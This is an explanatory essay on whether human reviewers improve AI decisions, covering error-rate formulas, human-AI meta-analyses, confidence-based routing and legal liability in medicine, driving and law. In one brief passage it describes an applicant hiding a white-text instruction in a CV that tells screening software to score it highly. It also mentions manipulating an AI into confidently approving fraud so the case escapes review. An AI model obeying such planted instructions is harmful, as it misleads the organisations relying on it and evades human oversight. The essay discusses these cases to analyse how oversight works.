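A reviewer who catches half of an AI system's errors can still make its decisions less accurate, because reviewers also overturn outputs that were right. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

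The first term covers the AI's errors that get past the reviewer, and the second covers the errors that the reviewer adds.

The same reviewer, who corrects half the errors and spoils 2% of the correct outputs, cuts an error rate of 10% to 6.8% but raises one of 1% to 2.48%. To improve on the better system, the reviewer would have to keep *f* below about 0.51%, or roughly one correct output in 200.

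An organisation can check whether review is reducing errors by re-examining only the overrides. If a decision has only two possible answers, each override either corrects an error or introduces one, so review reduces errors only when more than half of the overrides are right. When the AI errs in 10% of cases, about 74% of this reviewer's overrides are right, and when it errs in 1%, about 20% are. At the 1% error rate, the organisation would need to re-examine only 248 overrides in 10,000 decisions.

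Reviewers can't easily raise *d* without also raising *f*. A reviewer who overrides the AI on a slight suspicion corrects more errors, but also spoils more correct outputs, than one who overrides only when certain. Suppose the reviewer of the 1% system becomes so reluctant to override that they correct only 20% of the errors and spoil 0.2% of the correct outputs. Review then lowers the error rate only from 1% to 0.998%, though the organisation still pays for it.

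### When some errors do more harm

These figures count all errors equally, but some errors are often more harmful than others. Suppose an AI system approves prescriptions, and its only errors are approving dangerous ones. A reviewer who wrongly holds back a safe prescription makes the patient wait a day. When *e* is 1%, the original reviewer corrects 50 errors in 10,000 cases and introduces 198. Review still does more good than harm if each corrected error would have been at least about four times as harmful as each introduced one, and a dangerous prescription is surely worse than a four-day wait.

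The reviewer's time also costs money. If each error the reviewer corrects is ten times as harmful as each delay the reviewer causes, the 10,000 reviews prevent as much harm as 500 delays would do, but they cause 198 delays. The pharmacy should pay for the reviews only if it would spend the same amount to prevent the difference of 302 delays.

Rare catastrophes make the case for review much stronger, at least in theory. Suppose one of the AI's 100 errors in 10,000 cases would kill somebody, and that this is 1,000 times as bad as any of the others. The reviewer corrects about 50 of the ordinary errors and adds 198, a net increase of about 148. Preventing the death would avoid as much harm as preventing 1,000 ordinary errors, so review is worthwhile if the reviewer has more than about a 15% chance of catching the fatal error.

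But a reviewer who catches half of all errors may catch far fewer of the fatal ones, especially if those look plausible. Reviewers can also cause disasters. If one in 200 of the outputs this reviewer spoiled led to a death, the reviewer would add about as many deaths as the AI caused. To justify review as protection against disasters, an organisation therefore needs to know how often reviewers prevent them and how often they cause them, which can't be worked out from an average catch rate.

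### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments on how people and AI perform together. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so most resembled human-in-the-loop arrangements.

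The 106 experiments produced 370 results on different scales. To compare them, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

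That average combines two opposite effects. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one of the papers, Cabrera and colleagues found both patterns with the same interface, the same participant pool and equally accurate AI.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
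|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For the combination to reach 90% on the birds, participants must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI made. On the hotel reviews, they spoiled correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. Another reason, which follows from the formula, is that a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil. Under either explanation, a task can move from the second row to the first as AI improves, even if the people doing it are as skilled as before.

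The *JAMA* essay on autonomous medical AI relies on this reversal, but the reversal is an average and won't hold in every case. Results varied enormously between experiments, and very little of that variation was due to chance. They also depended on the kind of task. Combinations showed a loss when participants chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and seemed to show a gain when participants produced something open-ended, such as text or an image (*g* = 0.19, though this gain could be chance). Most official review is of the first kind, because the reviewer approves or rejects.

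### Newer models and better-trained reviewers

Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's language models. The same three researchers have since built a meta-analysis, covering only generative AI, that AI agents carry out and update. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) reports results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

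The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual experiments. The AI agents may also have misread some papers. The three researchers checked samples of 30 at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check.

A more hopeful reading is that the experiments gave people no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants whether their answers were right. In the ten studies that did, the human and AI together slightly outperformed the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), while in the others they fell short (*g* = −0.17). The gap was wider where the AI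 also explained its answers (*g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

These comparisons are between studies that differed in many ways, and nobody had varied the feedback within a single experiment, so Berger and colleagues call for trials that do. If feedback does help reviewers, review could improve a good deal in some jobs. A doctor who reviews scans can find out from later tests who had cancer. But a recruiter never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so more practice wouldn't necessarily make the recruiter better at overriding the software.

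### Doctors with AI

Health care has the most evidence about trained professionals. The *JAMA* essay also relies on a 2025 review by Liu and colleagues of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that, in the same review, teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. This weakens the case for preventing anchoring by keeping the clinician's assessment separate from the AI's output, though the review averaged over AI outputs that were mostly helpful.

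Language models have modestly improved doctors' diagnoses. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found an effect size (*g*) of 0.20. A 2026 update covering 42 studies found a gain of 0.22, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). With a gain of that size, the average doctor using a language model would do better than about 59% of doctors without one. Most of the trials were reported in preprints or took place in simulated settings.

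Both versions compare assisted doctors with unassisted ones, so they don't show whether the doctor improved on the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, looked at studies that also tested the model alone and found that adding a clinician didn't always help. They had only ten studies, including two for diagnostic accuracy, where the results were compatible with anything from a 92% fall to a 32-fold improvement.

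*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 140 studies and classed 121 of them, or 86%, as positive. A study could count as positive because staff liked the system or finished sooner, so the 86% doesn't measure how much patients benefited. Only four of the 26 studies on treatment measured what happened to patients. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, 36 also reported how the AI did alone. An AI tool can therefore have many favourable studies without anyone having checked whether its human reviewer is useful.

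### Which answers people change

Few experiments report corrections and spoiled answers separately. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, report both for 3,957 questions that people overseeing AI might face, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. They chose questions that AI often gets wrong. Three paid raters answered each question, and the most common answer counted.

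Without help, the raters answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. Only the raters were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Always using the raters' answer instead of Sonnet's would therefore have lowered accuracy slightly. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78%.

The researchers then showed raters Sonnet's top three answers in random order, with a short reason for each. The raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet had got wrong, and rose by 7.3 percentage points on those it had got right. In the formula, both *d* and *f* fell, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A second kind of help, in which Google's Gemini split the task into smaller parts, raised overall accuracy by two points, but raters corrected fewer of that model's errors. An organisation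 that tracked only overall accuracy might have called this a success. The raters also became worse at recognising detailed unsafe plans.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't establish cause, but the pattern suggests that people add most when they judge a case independently. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written cases in which pooled diagnoses from doctors and AI models were more accurate than those of either group alone, because the two made different mistakes. The best results came from combining several people with several models, but that requires several doctors for each patient.

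A second AI model would be a cheaper reviewer than a person, but Sonnet and Gemini tended to miss the same safety questions more often than either model and the raters did. Someone who always chose the correct answer when at least one of the two sources gave it would have reached 74.9% accuracy with the two models and at least 78% with one model and the raters. The raters could therefore add more than a second model, even though they were less accurate, but only if somebody could tell when they were right.

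### What average accuracy leaves out

Nearly all these studies measure average performance on ordinary cases. If a fatal error occurs once in 10,000 outputs, an experiment in which 200 people each judge 30 different cases will more likely than not contain no such error. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that keeping people involved may be worthwhile even where AI is more accurate on average, if people reduce the number of rare but very serious errors, but their data can't show whether people do that.

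The studies also provide little evidence about deliberate manipulation. An applicant might hide an instruction in a CV, in white text on a white page, telling the software to score it highly. An error rate measured on honest CVs doesn't apply to a CV like this. A recruiter wouldn't see the hidden text, but might well notice that the applicant had no relevant experience.

A reviewer who adds errors while the AI works well may still be valuable when it breaks down. Suppose a faulty update raises the AI's error rate from 1% to 30%. The reviewer who had been adding 1.48 percentage points to the error rate now cuts it from 30% to 16.4%, if they still catch half the errors. Over time, review would reduce the total number of errors only if the AI were broken more than about 10% of the time. Most organisations would notice such a failure and switch the system off much sooner, so checking every case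 is an expensive way to guard against it, though it makes more sense where a single day of bad decisions would be intolerable.

### Sending people only some of the cases

Under selective review, the AI decides most cases alone and a person reviews those where human judgement seems most likely to help. These may be cases where the AI is uncertain, somebody contests the result, or a mistake would have serious consequences.

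Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and marks 500 decisions as uncertain, including 60 of the errors. A reviewer who sees only those 500, and again corrects half the errors and spoils 2% of the correct outputs, corrects 30 and spoils about 9. The total falls from 100 errors to 79. If the same reviewer had checked all 10,000 decisions, the total would have risen to 248. Selective review also takes a twentieth of the work of full review, although under the ICO's draft guidance the other 9,500 decisions would still be solely automated.

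This depends on the reviewer being good at the uncertain cases, which may be hard for everyone. If the reviewer wrongly changed 10% of the correct outputs among the 500, they would add 44 errors and remove 30. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that people did worse than OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on the questions where the model was least confident, getting 28.4% right against the model's 37.7%. People who saw the model's two best answers got 38.3% right, mainly by adopting correct suggestions rather than spotting wrong ones.

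The AI's confidence also has to be lower when it is wrong. If a system reports 99% confidence in every output and is right 99% of the time, its confidence matches its accuracy overall, but a reviewer can't use it to tell which 1% to check. In Xu and colleagues' full set of questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence was distributed similarly over its right and wrong answers. Using that confidence to choose between the model's answer and the human's raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. The room for improvement was small anyway, since people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

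Shi and colleagues tried many more ways of choosing, across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and source of answers. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 percentage points below using the better source alone. Sonnet stated more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Its stated confidence is therefore some help, but many confident mistakes remain.

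This kind of routing fails completely when the AI is confidently wrong, and the situations where people most want a reviewer often cause confident errors. A missing fact doesn't lower the AI's confidence if nothing in the file suggests it is missing. The AI may not detect that conditions are unfamiliar. Someone who manipulates it into approving a fraudulent claim will also try to make it confident, so that the claim never reaches a person.

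Organisations can reduce this risk by choosing some cases for review without relying on the AI's confidence, for example by how much harm an error could do. If missing an error is 100 times as harmful as spoiling a correct output, the reviewer with *d* at 50% and *f* at 2% does more good than harm whenever the AI's chance of being wrong exceeds about 0.04%, before counting the cost of the review. A clinic might reasonably have someone check every renewal of a blood thinner and let the AI renew hay fever tablets without review.

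Complaints are another signal, because the person affected may know a fact that the system lacks. But people who benefit from an error won't complain, and neither will people who never hear of the decision. To find those errors, an organisation would also have to send reviewers a random sample of the confident, low-stakes and uncontested cases. If 40 of the remaining 9,500 decisions are wrong, a random 500 will contain about two of them. Correcting those two hardly matters, but if the sample contains 20 errors, the organisation knows it can no longer trust the AI's confidence.

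## Who takes the blame when reviewed decisions go wrong

Even good reviewers miss some errors, and someone then has to answer for them. People who defend human review on legal and moral grounds assume that this person could have prevented the harm. Critics expect the blame to fall on whoever was nearest to the error, a person Elish described as a moral crumple zone. Experiments with mock jurors and two kinds of real case suggest that both happen.

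### A missed brain bleed

In 2025 Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published an experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* about radiologists who disagree with AI. They asked members of the public to act as jurors in a malpractice case. One group of 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, and the bleed left the patient with irreversible brain damage. Another group of 682 read about a radiologist who missed a lung cancer, and the patient died.

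AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the five versions of each case, which the researchers randomly assigned to jurors. In one, the radiologist worked without AI. In two others, the AI also missed the problem, and in one of these jurors learned that 1% of the AI's all-clears are wrong. In the last two, the AI flagged the problem and the radiologist disagreed, and in one of these jurors learned that half of the AI's alarms are false. The table gives the share of jurors who sided with the patient by finding that the radiologist hadn't met the duty of care.

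| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version. The share of people who sided with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher when the AI had caught the bleed than when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed it, the share was slightly lower than with no AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

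In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says radiologists may face an "AI penalty", perhaps because people think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". Part of the penalty seems reasonable, because a correct alarm suggests the bleed was visible on the scan, and the radiologist had been warned to look for it. But the jurors apparently assumed the warning was more reliable than it was, since learning about the false alarms reduced the share siding with the patient to 48.8%. The same information made much less difference in the lung cancer case, where the share fell from 78.7% to 73.1%. With about 136 people in each version, that fall could easily be chance.

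These are the opinions of individuals who read a short summary. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and have to reach a verdict together, so 72.9% isn't the radiologist's chance of losing. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. Richard Anderson, the malpractice insurer, has seen almost no lawsuits about AI so far, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). In Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026), he adds that there are established ways to sue doctors and hospitals but almost no precedent for holding AI accountable. If he's right, a patient's lawyer will usually sue the doctor.

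### When disagreeing is riskier than agreeing

A radiologist who knows about the AI penalty has a reason to go along with alarms she thinks are false. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and half of the alarms are false. She examines every scan and dismisses 45 alarms, of which 44 are false and one is a real bleed. Her judgement has spared 44 patients further tests, but the only dismissal that could lead to a lawsuit is the one she got wrong. If she had ordered tests for all 100 patients, probably nobody would have sued her.

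Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports Bernstein's concern that the legal risk of disagreeing with AI will lead to more "defensive medicine", meaning tests that doctors order mainly to protect themselves. These tests make patients anxious, and somebody has to pay for them. A radiologist who sends every flagged patient for tests without looking closely at the image is also rubber-stamping the AI's output, and the threat of a lawsuit encourages this.

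The size of this incentive depends on how much riskier it is to be wrong alone than to be wrong with the AI. Suppose a doctor has to choose between two treatments, and choosing wrongly would do equal harm either way. For the patient's sake, she should depart from the AI's choice whenever she thinks it is less than 50% likely to be right. Now suppose that she would lose 72.9% of lawsuits after wrongly departing from it and 50% after wrongly following it. To keep her own risk as low as possible, she should depart from it only when its chance of being right is below *p*, where

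0.729*p* = 0.5(1 − *p*).

This gives a *p* of about 41%. If she thinks the AI has a 45% chance of being right, overriding it is better for the patient, but following it is better for her. The two percentages come from a different kind of case, so the exact figure means little, but any extra penalty for dissent will push the threshold below 50%.

In the experiment, however, an AI all-clear didn't reliably protect a radiologist who had missed the same bleed unless jurors knew how rarely the AI's all-clears were wrong. When they knew, only 34% sided with the patient. They may have reasoned that a bleed must be very hard to see if such a good system missed it. The researchers suggest instead that any mention of error rates reminds jurors that mistakes happen.

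Telling jurors the error rate therefore helps a radiologist who disagrees with a poor system, and one who agrees with a good system. Better AI could take away the first benefit. The researchers tested alarms that were wrong half the time. A radiologist who dismissed an alarm from a system that is wrong 1% of the time would probably prefer the jury not to know the error rate. So as AI improves, reviewers may have more reason to agree with it, including in the few cases where it's wrong.

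### Choosing a dose with or without the AI's support

Anderson warns that doctors who follow unusual AI advice put themselves at risk. The experiments don't support this warning very well. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a doctor accepts or rejects an AI's recommendation and the patient is harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated this experiment with 1,202 Americans and extended it to Germany.

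In the case, an AI recommends either the standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The doctor accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and the patient gets worse. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The Americans' average ratings are easiest to compare by the dose the patient received.

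| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised a doctor's rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. Doctors who followed unusual advice were rated about the same as those who rejected it, because they had the AI's support but gave a nonstandard dose. Doctors who rejected an AI's recommendation of standard care were rated lowest, because they gave a nonstandard dose without the AI's support.

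In Germany, courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often decide the case, so Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German physicians. The physicians too judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice (5.31) than for accepting it (6.03), so being judged by experts doesn't seem to remove a doctor's incentive to agree with the advice.

These differences are small on a seven-point scale, and on average every group thought the doctor's decision was fairly reasonable. The answers date from 2023 and 2024, when people had less experience with AI. But nothing in them suggests that a doctor who overrides an AI and turns out to be wrong will get credit for thinking independently.

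### Reading the scan twice

Doctors may be able to protect themselves by changing how they work. In a later experiment by Bernstein's group, 282 mock jurors read about the same missed brain bleed, which an AI had again caught. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other he read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of jurors found that he had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan once, and 53% when he read it twice. The second figure is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier study, so the extra reading may remove most of the added blame for missing something the AI caught.

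Jurors gave the radiologist credit for taking more care, even though he missed the bleed both times and the second reading didn't help the patient. That makes sense if two readings usually catch more bleeds, but forming a view first didn't help in the heart-sound study. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading because it looks good in court, without making its patients safer.

Double reading also takes time. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that each practice must weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk. But a manager who wants more scans read per day can decide that one reading is enough, and jurors may then blame the radiologist for taking too little care.

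### The Uber test driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was a "human on the loop", meaning that she was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also waited a second before responding to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, and alerted Vasquez only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had turned off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. A few months before the crash, it had also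 cut the staff in each test car from two people to one.

Vasquez had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. A television show was streaming on her phone, but her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been checking work messages on another device. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was that her phone had distracted her, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

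Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash, and in 2019 a county prosecutor said there was no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury did indict the driver, Vasquez, for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Vasquez was partly responsible, not just a scapegoat. She had a brake pedal and a view of the road, and the police concluded that she could have stopped in time if she had been watching. But Uber gave her the kind of monitoring job that people do badly, as Bainbridge had pointed out 35 years earlier. Uber could have kept a second person in the car or left the emergency braking on, and it had months to consider either step.

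### Invented citations

Courts have had less trouble deciding whom to blame for legal filings that cite cases an AI made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about invented citations and other AI errors in filings. It passed 500 decisions in autumn 2025, when he was adding several a day. Many of the decisions concern people who had no lawyer.

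The first widely reported case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Judges have since become stricter. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, lawyers from Butler Snow were defending the former head of Alabama's prisons. One of them used ChatGPT to find supporting cases and added them to two motions without looking them up. Neither the colleague who signed the motions nor the head of the team, whose name was also on them, checked the additions. In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She doubted that fines were enough to deter lawyers, given how many cases there had already been.

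Manasco didn't punish the firm, because it had warned its lawyers about the risk and responded properly once the error was discovered. She also released two other lawyers who had worked on the case. So the blame went to the people who could have checked the citations and had a duty to.

An English High Court ruling from June 2025 addressed the responsibility of managers as well as individual lawyers. In one of the two cases, a solicitor had relied on his own client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The court referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators. It also said that guidance alone was not enough and that the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to prevent such mistakes.

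### Who could have prevented the error

The safety driver and the lawyers were all careless and could all have prevented the errors, but their tasks were very different. A lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes, at any time before the deadline, and know for certain whether the case exists. She can delete a fake one without asking anyone. Vasquez had to stay alert for hours for an emergency that might never come, then react within seconds. It's much fairer to put all the blame on someone who skipped an easy check than on someone who failed at a task most people would eventually fail.

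A reviewer, like everyone else involved, therefore deserves blame to the extent that they had the time, information and power to prevent the error. Vasquez deserves some blame by this test, but Uber's managers also had time to fix the system, knew much more about its weaknesses and had far more power over it. The main problem with the outcome is that prosecutors charged only her.

Jurors don't necessarily apply the test this way. Johns Hopkins researchers, whom Bettelheim quotes, wrote that people see the operator as controlling the technology, and so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". They found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators. Naming a reviewer may itself create the impression that somebody was in control.

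Contracts can also shift responsibility from the developer to the reviewer. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer of a tool that screens for heart abnormalities escaped liability in an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. That is fair if the doctor could see the evidence and disagree with the tool, but a developer can put the same term in the licence for a system that no doctor could realistically check.

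### A liability shield for doctors

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that splits responsibility for harm from clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The framework also targets contract clauses that protect vendors from the cost of claims. In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient.

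Under the AMA's policy, hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they required doctors to use a particular product. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The insurance matters because a patient who can't sue the doctor needs someone else who can pay.

The AMA's best examples are cases where the doctor couldn't have known about the problem. An AI system might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may be unable to check what data it used. Legal and medical experts add that a triage system might rank an urgent patient as a minor case without the attending doctor finding out. These doctors lacked the information to prevent the error, so shielding them from liability would put the cost on someone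 who had more control.

One objection to protecting doctors from lawsuits is that it gives them less reason to check the AI's work. If lawmakers keep a doctor involved to catch the AI's mistakes but remove the penalty for missing them, the doctor may sign off without checking carefully, and patients may benefit little from the review.

The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where for many years active-duty patients could not sue for malpractice but their families could. They estimated in 2019 that immunity from lawsuits reduced the intensity of inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This suggests that fear of lawsuits produces some unnecessary care, and that doctors have other reasons to be careful. But the study covered treatment in general. Checking an AI that is nearly always right is duller work, and doctors might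 neglect it sooner if patients couldn't sue.

The protection would depend largely on what "as intended" means. If the manufacturer's instructions require doctors to verify every output, a doctor who approves one without reading it hasn't used the product as intended and gets no protection. That would answer the objection, but it would also give manufacturers a reason to require more checking than anyone has time for, so that doctors were almost never protected. A legislature could avoid this by protecting doctors who made the checks that were realistic with the time and records they had. A radiologist who never opened the scan would still be liable, and if the hospital had allowed her 30 seconds for each scan, it would be responsible for that limit.
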